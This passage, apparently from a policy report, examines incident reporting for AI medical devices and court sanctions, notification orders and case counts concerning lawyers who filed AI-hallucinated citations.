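Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023 and found reported adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. So manufacturers recalled at least a few AI devices with no reported adverse events. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice.

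In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of harm from such devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted in full as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The system was on the market for about three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA received eight reports about it, one involving an injury. From then until November 2025 the FDA received at least 100, and at least ten people were injured. In most of the injury reports, the system had allegedly given surgeons the wrong position of instruments inside a patient's head. Two patients who had strokes are suing.

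Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The increase from about three reports a year to about 25 is still striking. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so part of the increase may come from more surgeons using the system. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page warns that these reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it.

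Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A report that an AI heart monitor missed an abnormal rhythm does not show whether the algorithm, the battery or the user was at fault. Medtronic, which makes such monitors, reviewed 16 reports of missed events and concluded that its device had missed only one.

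Fewer staff remain to investigate these questions. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in 2025. The government says it applies the same rigorous standards as before. Adverse-event reports matter more for AI devices than for drugs, because few of these devices go through clinical trials first. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found three devices whose makers or users had studied effects such as deaths or readmissions.

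The FDA has started to respond. Taylor (2026) reported in October that AI and surgical robots were among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In November the head of ECRI, a medical technology safety non-profit, said that the FDA had hired it to help decide how to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. ECRI also runs its own network for reporting device problems, which now covers AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Measuring how a device performs across many hospitals could reveal the gradual failures that individual reports miss.

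### Do registers prevent repetition?

Registers are most useful as warnings. Despite their criticism, the researchers who studied late reports accept that MAUDE often informs the FDA's safety actions, and an unusual cluster of reports can show investigators where to look, as it did with TruDi. Registers can also help hospitals learn from past events. Minnesota has collected detailed accounts of more than 5,000 events over 20 years, which its Department of Health uses to work out how hospitals can prevent future ones.

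Incident registers teach only if somebody acts on the lessons, and hospitals often do not. The inspector general found that hospitals investigated few of the events they had captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Its 2012 report had similar findings. A hospital that records an event but does not change its practice has learned little from it, and other hospitals will learn even less.

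There is almost no evidence on specific deterrence. The nearest is that three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports to the FDA between 2019 and 2022. These companies repeatedly missed a legal deadline while their reports, with the dates, went into MAUDE, the FDA's public database. They are very large and would produce many late reports even at an average rate of lateness, so this does not prove that they were unusually careless. But being on a public register was evidently not enough to make them punctual. Investors and customers do not read MAUDE for filing dates, so publishing the dates there adds very little to the expected sanction.

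Minnesota's register would be a better place to look, because it has named the same hospitals year after year. A researcher could see whether a hospital reports fewer wrong-site operations after the local newspaper has covered one, but a drop could mean either that the hospital had become safer or that it was reporting less. The inspector general's method could settle which. Reviewers would read a sample of patient records from named hospitals in Minnesota, and from similar hospitals in a state that names nobody, before and after a bad year. This would be expensive, but less so than assuming for another 20 years that publication works. The new AI incident laws, which send reports to officials and keep them from the public, will need an independent count even more, since nobody outside government will be able to check the reports.

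## What courts have ordered lawyers to disclose

An opponent or the judge has usually found a hallucinated citation before the court punishes the lawyer, so judges seldom depend on self-reporting. Their orders specify whom else the lawyer must notify. In 2023 this was one client and a few judges, but by 2026 it could be the client, opponent and judge in every case the lawyer had pending.

### Where the power comes from

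Rule 11 allows "nonmonetary directives" as well as fines, so a judge can use it to make a lawyer write to a client. A 1993 note from the committee behind the rule, which Castel quotes in *Mata*, gives examples of sanctions, including striking out the document, a reprimand, compulsory training and referral to disciplinary authorities. The list is open-ended but does not mention notice to clients or other courts. Because the rule limits a sanction to what is enough to deter, notice ordered under it ought to have some deterrent purpose.

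If the opponent asks for sanctions, the rule gives the lawyer 21 days to avoid them by withdrawing or correcting the filing. This grace period does not apply when a judge acts on his own initiative, as Castel did.

Courts also have an *inherent power* to discipline people who appear before them, even for misconduct that no written rule covers. The US Supreme Court held in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) that judges must use this power with restraint, and appeals courts require a finding of bad faith or something equivalent. Federal appeals courts can also discipline lawyers under a rule of their own for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar".

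In the Alabama prison case, Manasco could sanction the lawyers only under the court's inherent power. Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and both motions that cited false cases were discovery motions. Alabama's professional rule on honesty to courts forbids knowing falsehoods, and none of the three lawyers knew the cases were false. To use the inherent power, she had to find that each lawyer's failure to check the cases was as bad as bad faith. Rule 11's cap on sanctions did not bind her, but she still looked for the least severe sanction that would deter.

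### Letters to the client and the judges

Judge Castel gave the lawyers in *Mata* 14 days to mail a letter to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of one of six invented opinions. Each letter had to include the sanctions order, the hearing transcript and the affidavit with the fake opinions attached, so the recipients would read the judge's account as well as the lawyers'. He did not order an apology, because a compelled one would not be sincere.

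The letters probably deterred very little. Of the client and judges who received them, only the client could have taken business away from the lawyers. Castel called the $5,000 penalty sufficient for deterrence and discussed the letters separately.

In deciding what would deter these lawyers, the judge weighed the "significant publicity" in the press, their remorse and their clean disciplinary records, and concluded that they were unlikely to do it again. In terms of the expected sanction, he treated a large reputational loss as a substitute for a larger fine.

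### *Johnson v. Dunn*

Two years later, the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama went much further in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). William Cranford had drafted two routine motions, one asking permission to question a prisoner under oath and the other asking the court to make him answer questions and hand over documents. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added five citations without looking any of them up. One was supposedly a 2021 decision refusing to delay a deposition, but the only case the judge could find by that name was a 1939 appeal over a traffic offence. Cranford checked the additions for grammar, signed the motions and filed them. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and never reviewed the other.

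In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly wrong, and it required written permission and full checks for any use in research. It had an AI committee, and some of its lawyers had published articles on the danger. Reeves admitted knowing the policy and breaking it. Manasco released the firm from the proceedings because it had acted reasonably. The case is therefore weak evidence that publicity works by educating lawyers, since Reeves had already been warned.

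Butler Snow asked for a modest sanction, partly because the press coverage had been so heavy. Manasco refused to take the coverage into account because she thought courts, not journalists, should discipline lawyers. Castel, by contrast, did consider publicity. If lawyers respond to the total harm they suffer from being caught, Castel's approach comes closer to equal treatment, because when judges ignore publicity, lawyers at well-known firms suffer more for the same mistake. The advantage of Manasco's approach is that judges don't have to guess how much harm the publicity did.

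She also surveyed earlier cases, in which most fines ran from $500 to $5,000, and decided that similar sanctions would not be enough. If fines and embarrassment worked, she reasoned, there "would not be so many cases to cite". The inference is weak, because a list of people who offended after *Mata* leaves out everyone who read about *Mata* and started checking, and it doesn't show how many more lawyers were using chatbots by 2025. At most, the list shows that small fines and embarrassment had not deterred everybody.

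Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She gave them ten days to send the order to everyone on a list that included clients and colleagues, and then 24 hours to certify that they had done it.

She meant the notice mainly to protect other people's proceedings, and relied on publication in the *Federal Supplement* to deter other lawyers. Publication was probably a weaker deterrent than the notice. *Mata* is in the same series, and lawyers mostly find published orders by searching for them. People also had to look for the old mine safety website, and few visited it.

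The protective reason explains how she could order more exposure after finding that embarrassment had failed. But she also wanted a sanction that would make misuse "unprofitable", and she complained that punishment has little effect when a client learns of the misconduct and keeps the lawyer anyway. She had this case in mind. Lunsford's most important client, the Alabama Attorney General's office, already knew everything the order would disclose to it, and its representative had told her at the hearing that he was still the office's "counsel of choice".

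### Orders that copied or changed the terms

Several judges have since used versions of Manasco's notice clause, and she has reused it herself.

| Case | Who must receive the order | Which cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (New York, June 2023) | The client and the judges falsely named as authors | That case |
| *Johnson* (Alabama, July 2025) | Clients, opponents and judges, plus every lawyer in the firm | All the lawyers' pending cases |
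| *Billups* (Mississippi, December 2025) | Judges | All the lawyers' pending cases |
| *Rivera* (Alabama, March 2026) | As in *Johnson* | All pending cases of the lawyer and of his firm |
| *Heimkes* (Alabama, March 2026) | Anyone who reads the court file, plus licensing bodies and the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts | All open cases, and every new one for 12 months |
| *Lnu* (Ninth Circuit, June 2026) | As in *Johnson* | All the lawyers' pending cases |

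The lawyers in *Billups*, an age discrimination suit, had used the chatbot Grok. The judge also disqualified them and ordered an internal audit of the substantive filings in the case, according to the *AI sanction cases archive* (2025), a blog that summarises such rulings.

The best reason for telling clients comes from *Rivera v. Triad Properties Corporation* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Just after midnight, Joshua Watkins, who represented a family that owned a supermarket, filed a brief that cited a Utah decision that does not exist. At 4:28 that morning he emailed the judge's office a version with several citations changed. When challenged, he blamed a computer error, his opponents and the court's staff. Judge Manasco opened a second inquiry into whether he had kept his clients informed. He said he had, and Dulce Rivera, a member of the family,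 said he had not. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the finding that his account was "unworthy of belief". A client whose case is in danger because of the lawyer's misconduct may be the last to hear of it, and a lawyer who has hidden the problem from the judge is unlikely to explain it candidly to the client.

Manasco also extended the notice clause to Watkins's firm, which had paid for and encouraged AI use but could not explain how it enforced any rules about it. She suspended Watkins from practice in her district for three months, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, and ordered about $47,000 in legal fees.

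Other judges have tried to make sure that the client learns of the sanctions. In November 2025 one federal court required a lawyer to give his client the sanctions order and to file a notarised affidavit from the client. It also required him, for two years, to attach the order to any new complaint he filed in that district.

The *Heimkes* order also applies to future cases. Franklin Hollis Eaton Jr. must file it publicly in every open case and in every case he joins for a year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026). Judge Terry Moorer recommended that the Alabama bar find him incompetent to practise. The filings can reach people who have yet to meet Eaton, while the notice in *Johnson* went to people already dealing with the lawyers. A new opponent who sees the order will presumably check Eaton's citations, making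 any further false ones more likely to be caught, and a prospective client who hears of it may hire someone else.

For six months in 2026, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida required a lawyer to tell a disciplinary committee whenever any court asked whether her papers contained AI hallucinations, even if that court did not punish her. Staying silent would have been risky because a judge's question usually leaves a trace in the court record.

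The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, copied Manasco's clause almost word for word in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case. It also required every lawyer at the firm, for two years, to include a sworn statement in each filing that says whether anyone used generative AI, names the tool, and certifies that the citations are real. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had considered a similar duty for everyone who filed papers there. It dropped the idea after people argued in many of the 13 public comments that existing rules already required accuracy.

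Milder orders aim to educate lawyers. In May 2026 a federal judge in California imposed a $1,001 sanction and told the lawyer to circulate the ruling inside the firm, according to Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reported that Judge Mark Kearney in Philadelphia ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid group and another to share his firm's new AI policy with local colleagues as a "lesson". A judge in Maine ordered a course on AI and clear office procedures, Bloomberg Law reported in May 2026. The publicity that follows an invented case therefore depends heavily on the judge.

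*Rivera* and *Heimkes* are not proof that *Johnson* failed to deter, because the lawyers in both cases filed their briefs before Manasco issued the *Johnson* order on 23 July 2025. Watkins filed his in May and Eaton filed his on 15 July.

### What the notices cost

Within weeks of the *Johnson* order, a $200,000 contract for Lunsford to defend Alabama's prison department in another lawsuit came before a committee of state legislators. Representative Chris England asked why the state was still using him, and the committee delayed the contract. Alabama Daily News' *Lawmaker questions AG's office for prison lawsuits resolution plan* explains that any member can delay a contract for up to 45 days without a vote, but the committee cannot cancel one. The department had paid $12.7 million in legal fees that fiscal year, all of it to Lunsford and Butler Snow, so the delayed contract was worth less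 than 2% of that amount.

The sanction was also only part of England's complaint, which was mostly about paying private lawyers for years without settling anything, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Lawmakers hold contract for attorney sanctioned over AI-generated citations in prison case*. The state's Chief Deputy Attorney General replied that Lunsford "did not have a lot of culpability". Lunsford was replacing a Butler Snow colleague whom the state had taken off the case for using ChatGPT, so the lawyer who failed to check the chatbot's output did not lose work.

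In the summer of 2026 the prison department proposed another $200,000 contract with Butler Snow, this time to monitor the bankruptcy of its former health care provider. *Proposed ADOC contract will breathe new life into an old controversy*, an opinion column in Alabama Political Reporter, expected the contract to renew a fight over Lunsford's seat on that provider's board. The column puts his earnings from the state between 2020 and 2025 at more than $42 million and says no one has ever claimed he did a bad job. Though hostile to him, it does not mention the fake citations, over which a federal judge had publicly reprimanded him a year earlier.

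The order still led to the three lawyers losing their role in the prison case, and there is no public record of how their other clients responded. But Lunsford's most important client had decided that his knowledge of its cases outweighed his lapse. This is consistent with the theory, since a reputational penalty depends on how easily a client can find another lawyer.

A smaller sanction had a more serious consequence for T. Michael Morgan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined lawyers from the injury firm Morgan & Morgan and another firm a total of $5,000 for citing eight nonexistent cases, according to the ABA Journal's *No. 42 law firm by head count sanctioned over fake case citations*. Morgan's associate had written the motions, and Morgan had signed them without reading them. Fifteen months later he asked for the court permission that out-of-state lawyers need, so that he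 could join a lawsuit over the theft of body parts from Harvard's morgue. Salinger (2026) refused the request in *Wilder v. President & Fellows of Harvard College*.

Morgan had disclosed the Wyoming sanction himself but did not say what he had changed since. Justice Salinger wrote that he "made no showing that he has learned from his mistakes", according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer can't represent plaintiffs in morgue scandal because of past AI errors*. The second ground for denying the request was that Morgan had filed it himself before he had permission to file anything in Massachusetts. Law360's *Morgan & Morgan Atty Barred From Harvard Suit Over AI Error* quotes the judge's view that this breach of state law was not minor.

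Morgan tried again in June, but Salinger would not reconsider (Muyskens, 2026, *Morgan & Morgan Atty Again Blocked From Harvard Suit*). He declined to vacate the refusal or to let the plaintiffs withdraw the original request. The firm kept the case because three of its other lawyers were already on it, and two lawyers from a Boston firm joined the day before the ruling. The damage fell on Morgan personally, as Rule 11 intends.

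The two histories differ more in what the person who heard about the sanction could do than in how well known it was. Alabama's lawyers would have had to replace someone who had defended its prisons for 20 years, while Salinger only had to say no. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, takes the Morgan ruling as a sign that an AI lapse in one place can count against a lawyer elsewhere. The ruling also gives a sanctioned lawyer a reason to reform and keep records of those reforms, because the next judge may ask.

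### Whether owning up pays

The *Lnu* lawyers had a choice about disclosure. While preparing for the hearing, William Rounds found that two cases cited in the brief, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", did not exist. The government's lawyers had missed this. Both sides had asked the court to decide the appeal without a hearing, and if it had agreed, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

Rounds told his colleague Mike Singh Sethi, who had signed the brief. Sethi then asked to correct two "typographical errors" by citing real cases with similar names instead, *Udo* and *Lai*, but neither supported the point. At the hearing Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

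The Ninth Circuit fined each man $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they filed the correction. It also explained that a lawyer correcting an error must immediately tell the court and the opponent what the error was and how it came about, and that quietly replacing a fake case with a real one is not a proper correction. Sethi had done that in another appeal even after the judges had begun their inquiry.

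*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) described a similar evasion in the Fifth Circuit. Heather Hersh's brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the judges asked how she had checked it, Hersh blamed publicly available versions of the cases. The judges searched the summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. Hersh did not admit to using AI until they asked directly, and then admitted only to using it to organise her arguments. The judges sanctioned her $2,500 and said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. A Texas federal court had given Hersh a non-monetary sanction eight months earlier.

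In *Lichfield v. Kubler*, the Tenth Circuit added in July 2026 that lawyers should correct such errors "explicitly and without prompting". The lawyer in that case had filed a correction the day after the judges raised the problem at a hearing. *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught* quotes the passage.

Outcomes across many cases fit what these courts say. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent US matters involving lawyers, drawn from a public database of AI hallucination cases. Nearly every error that was important to the case led to a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or made new errors after being told of earlier ones, and much less common when they promptly admitted the mistake.

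This is a correlation, and Feldman's sample omits two groups of lawyers. Those who corrected a brief so early that no judge wrote an order are missing, which makes candour look less rewarding than it is. Those who successfully concealed an error are also missing, which makes concealment look worse than it is. The sample compares admitting an error with trying to hide it and failing, but a lawyer who has just found a fake in his own brief is choosing between admitting it and hiding it, possibly without being caught. For that lawyer, the concealment condition matters more than the average sanction.

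Courts have also not consistently given lighter sanctions to lawyers who admit their misconduct. The Butler Snow lawyers admitted everything within three days of the judge's first order, yet they were disqualified and had to give notice in all their cases. Hersh misled three appeals judges and only had to pay $2,500. The cases were before different courts, which explains some of the difference, but the contrast does little to encourage honesty.

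Manasco partly rewarded candour. She suspended Watkins, whom she found to have lied repeatedly, but not the Butler Snow lawyers. Yet both orders contain the same notice clause. That makes some sense if notice exists to protect other people, who need to know about the misuse either way. But it also means that a lawyer facing Manasco cannot reduce the publicity by telling the truth.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, another 2025 case, a retired judge instead declined to name the individual lawyers because their admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere", though he made two large law firms pay about $31,000. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) cites the case with approval. Offering anonymity for a full confession uses the threat of publicity to encourage lawyers to speak and requires no court resources, but it leaves the lawyers' other clients uninformed.

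### Lawyers who never used the tool

Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and Hamilton, a law professor, think *Johnson* went too far. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT. The motions stated the law correctly apart from the citations, and the opponent lost little beyond the time it took to expose those citations. Five days before the order, a bankruptcy judge in *In re Martin* responded to a comparable brief with a $5,500 fine and a training course. Artigliere and Hamilton also quote a federal judge in Texas, Xavier Rodriguez, who sees "an overreaction by a lot of judges" and compares missing an AI error to missing a junior lawyer's error.

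Under one proposal, judges would score each lawyer separately on harm, culpability, candour and the need for deterrence, and would also consider the effect on uninvolved clients. On the proposed scale of penalties, publication for a middling case would go only to the parties.

The reply is that the offence was filing invented cases, not using AI. In the Ninth Circuit's words, lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", and it does not matter whether a machine or a person made up the case. On this view, Cranford and Lunsford were also at fault, even though they had trusted Reeves. Cranford testified that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added, and Lunsford made no effort to verify the motion he approved, so any invented case that a senior colleague inserted would have reached the judge unchecked. Lunsford had also asked to miss the hearing on the matter.

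The reply also makes sense as deterrence, because the threat of sanctions can lead supervisors to ask about AI use. If only the person who typed the prompt risked sanctions, a supervisor would be better off not asking.

It is a weaker argument for telling every client. Manasco thought suspension unnecessary to protect other courts because outside lawyers had checked 330 of the team's filings and found nothing wrong. That audit also weakens the case for warning those courts, though it covered only federal cases in Alabama and their appeals, and the notice also went to state courts. The penalty also depends on the lawyer's caseload, since someone with 100 pending cases must confess to more clients than someone with three, whatever each of them did.

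Details also get lost as people repeat the news. England told the committee that the state had hired "someone who's using AI to file motions", which was true of Reeves but not of Lunsford. The order makes clear what each lawyer did, but few recipients will read dozens of pages to find out. A one-page notice stating each lawyer's part would be fairer to Cranford and Lunsford and more useful to a client deciding whether to worry. A judge could also excuse a lawyer from sending the notice in any case where an independent audit had already cleared the filings.

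## Counting the cases: has publicity reduced AI-tainted filings?

Judges who order notice or publication hope that other lawyers will take more care, so the obvious test is to count how often invented cases still reach the courts. Nearly everyone who tries this uses the same list. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher in Paris, started it in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a real problem and could find little data (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

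Case totals alone are not a safe basis for judging whether publicity works, because they also depend on how many people draft with AI and how often somebody catches them. The totals rose for three years, and many commentators concluded that publicity had failed. Quarterly totals began to fall in 2026, but that does not establish that publicity has started to work.

### What gets onto the list

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision when a court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use and calls this a "judgment call". He does not try to track fake citations that no judge wrote about. About two-thirds of the entries are American, partly because US court records are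 easier to search.

Not every entry is a sanction, and many are only warnings or orders to explain a filing. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the file on 12 October. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 (27%) recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000, and these sums include both fines and opponents' legal fees.

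The list also records some notification orders. According to Charlotin's summaries, judges in five of the latest 18 US entries for lawyers in early May 2026 made the lawyer pass on the order or report the sanction, for instance to the client, the state bar or other courts. Eighteen entries are too few to estimate how common such orders are, but the orders are clearly no longer unusual.

Self-represented litigants account for 885 US entries, more than lawyers do. Courts seldom fine them. None of their 27 latest US entries in early May recorded a payment, and most recorded a warning. Many do not know that AI can invent cases, and they lack the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). A warning may teach them something, but professional shame has little effect on them.

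### Growth by year

Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers is the best place to look for an effect on the profession.

| Year of decision | US entries involving lawyers | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | |
| 2024 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| 2025 | 207 | 15 times |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | 2.2 times, at an annual rate |

10 October was the 283rd day of the year, so the annual rate for 2026 is 361 ÷ 283 × 365, or about 465.

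Part of the fifteenfold jump probably comes from how the cases were counted. Charlotin began his list in April 2025 and had to find earlier decisions retrospectively, so he is more likely to have missed a brief warning from 2024 than a recent one.

To see what else could move the total, it helps to split it into three parts:

E = N × m × c

E is the number of entries on the list, N is the number of filings that people draft with AI, m is the share of those that reach the court with an invented citation, and c is the chance that such a filing is listed. Deterrence works mainly by lowering m, though it may also lower N if frightened lawyers stop using AI.

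E for lawyers grew about 2.25 times between 2025 and 2026, but we can't tell from the list whether m rose, fell or stayed the same. If N and c each grew by half, m did not change. If both doubled, m fell by 44%. If neither changed, m more than doubled.

There are good reasons to think that c has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free citation-checking tools from Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, and Charlotin has built his own checker. Judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted on an ethics blog (Currier, 2026). Breach notification laws similarly made breaches more visible. Better detection inflates the count now, but it should also make lawyers more careful and so may reduce misuse later.

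### Entries per lawyer who uses AI

Surveys give a rough idea of N for lawyers, although they measure how many lawyers use AI, not how many briefs they write with it. An American Bar Association survey of 512 lawyers in private practice found that 11% used AI tools in 2023 and 30% in 2024, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025). Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think Of AI* (2025) reported a rise from 35% to 54% in a year among lawyers at private firms. 8am (2026), a legal software company, found that use of general-purpose AI tools rose from 31% to 69%. Its survey covered more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026).

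The closest figure for 2026 covers only summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of them used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share is probably lower among older lawyers, so the table below assumes that 70% to 100% of all lawyers used AI in 2026. It also assumes that the United States had 1.3 million lawyers throughout.

| Year | Share of lawyers using AI | Lawyers using AI | US entries involving lawyers | Entries per 100,000 lawyers using AI |
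|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | 143,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 30–35% | 390,000–455,000 | 14 | 3–4 |
| 2025 | 54–69% | 702,000–897,000 | 207 | 23–29 |
| 2026, annual rate | 70–100% | 910,000–1,300,000 | 465 | 36–51 |

On these figures, the rate rose by a factor of six to ten in 2025 and 1.2 to 2.2 in 2026. Even if every lawyer in the country now uses AI, growth in users cannot account for all of the growth in entries. But someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2024 and drafts every brief with it in 2026 counts as one user in both years. Either heavier use or better detection could easily explain a 1.2-fold increase.

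The ranges in the table also understate how much the surveys disagree. For 2024, ABA Journal reported that 18% of solo lawyers used AI, while a survey by the software company Smokeball found 53% among small and solo firms, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025). Applied to the whole profession, those shares would give about six and two entries per 100,000 users, respectively. Solo and small firms matter most here, since *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) found that 90% of the firms in 114 US cases involving lawyers had 25 lawyers or fewer.

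Even the highest estimate for 2026 amounts to one lawyer in 2,000 per year. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Clio, another legal software company, counts about 955 documented hallucinations among some 40 million US court cases since January 2023 in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026). That is one in 42,000, although many of those cases probably never involved a brief with citations. If the documented share is this small, a sanction could halve it without anyone noticing much difference in court.

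### The fall in 2026

Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to Robert's article in late November. The daily rate fell from 5.1 cases to 4.8, then 4.1, then 2.2. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total on 29 December 2025 as 712. The November total includes 1,390 cases from 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years, and the October figures in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) leave 939. So the list now has about 230 more cases from before 2026 than it did at the end of 2025. A few of them date from the last days of December, but he must have found most of them later. The third quarter of 2026 would need only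 23% more cases to match the first, and the fourth-quarter figure is the least complete.

The growth rate of the whole list is less sensitive to this problem, because it counts cases when Charlotin adds them. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, the list had 1,455 cases on 17 May and 2,022 on 7 September. That is 5.0 additions a day. He added 4.9 a day from then until 10 October, and 3.4 a day from 10 October to 23 November. This suggests a real slowdown in the autumn, unless he had less time for the list or Robert took the total some days before publication.

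If the slowdown is real, its timing fits deterrence fairly well. Judges rule months after a lawyer files, and in *Rivera* the sanctions came ten months after the brief. If lawyers became more careful after the Alabama prison order of July 2025, the number of decisions should have started to fall around spring 2026, as it did.

Better models are another possible explanation, but the evidence that models have improved is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting prompts, with more than 8,000 citations checked against legal databases. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than their predecessors, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, and newer models also put more citations in each document. Models released since then may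 well be better.

Judges may also have lost interest in fake citations and now mention them only briefly, and Charlotin leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing. Or the errors may have become harder to detect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes the plain "fake case" from the trickier misstatement of what a real case decided. Catching a misstatement requires reading the decision.

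### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants may help separate the effect of publicity from that of better models, which benefit both groups. If publicity caused the slowdown, entries for lawyers should fall relative to those for self-represented litigants.

Charlotin's quarterly totals combine lawyers and self-represented litigants, but two downloads of his file a year apart allow a rough comparison. On 9 October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 117 US entries involving lawyers, public defenders or paralegals and 160 involving self-represented litigants. A year later Vaquill's figures were 587 and 885, which is 5.0 times as many entries for lawyers and 5.5 times as many for self-represented litigants. Lawyers made up 42% of the entries at the start and 39% of those added during the year, a difference that could easily be chance. Judges issued several of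 the harshest notification orders in that period, so this is some evidence against a large effect on lawyers, at least in decisions up to October 2026.

The comparison between lawyers and people without lawyers is weak evidence of deterrence, because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue in federal court without a lawyer, found a net increase of 9.8% in complaints that read like AI prose, and 13.9% among those not written on a standard form. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The growth was strongest among people without lawyers, according to the headline of KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without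 Lawyers* (2026). If people without lawyers took up AI faster than lawyers did, their entries would also grow faster, and lawyers would look deterred even if they were not.

These estimates of AI use are shaky. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own method on filings from Charlotin's list, where they could be confident that someone had used AI.

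### Lawyers caught again

Specific deterrence fails most clearly when a lawyer files fake citations after a judge has already punished him for doing so. Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, did this within one lawsuit in the federal court in Philadelphia. Judge Kai Scott had already fined him $2,500 for fake citations when he filed more in a dispute over travel costs. He asked for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950 because he had already paid more than $73,500 in sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). Scott ordered him to pay $5,000 and take more training, and warned that she would refer him to the state's disciplinary board for a third offense.

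Scott only doubled the fine, although in theory a second fine has to be far larger to deter. The threat of referral is probably more serious, since it puts the lawyer's licence at risk.

Other repeat appearances are less clear. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, among them Chris Kachouroff, who represented Mike Lindell in the defamation suit *Coomer v. Lindell*. Four of the five, including Kachouroff, "allegedly misused AI in two separate cases". Her sample includes cases in which the court or the opponent only suspected AI use, so a lawyer's second appearance may be based on an allegation that no court confirmed.

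The fifth, a family-court lawyer named William Panichi, faced criticism in four cases within 30 days. He had probably filed most of those papers before the first judge ruled, so a sanction could not have deterred him from filing them, even though his record looks like the worst of all. Any count of repeat offenders therefore has to use filing dates, but the list gives decision dates.

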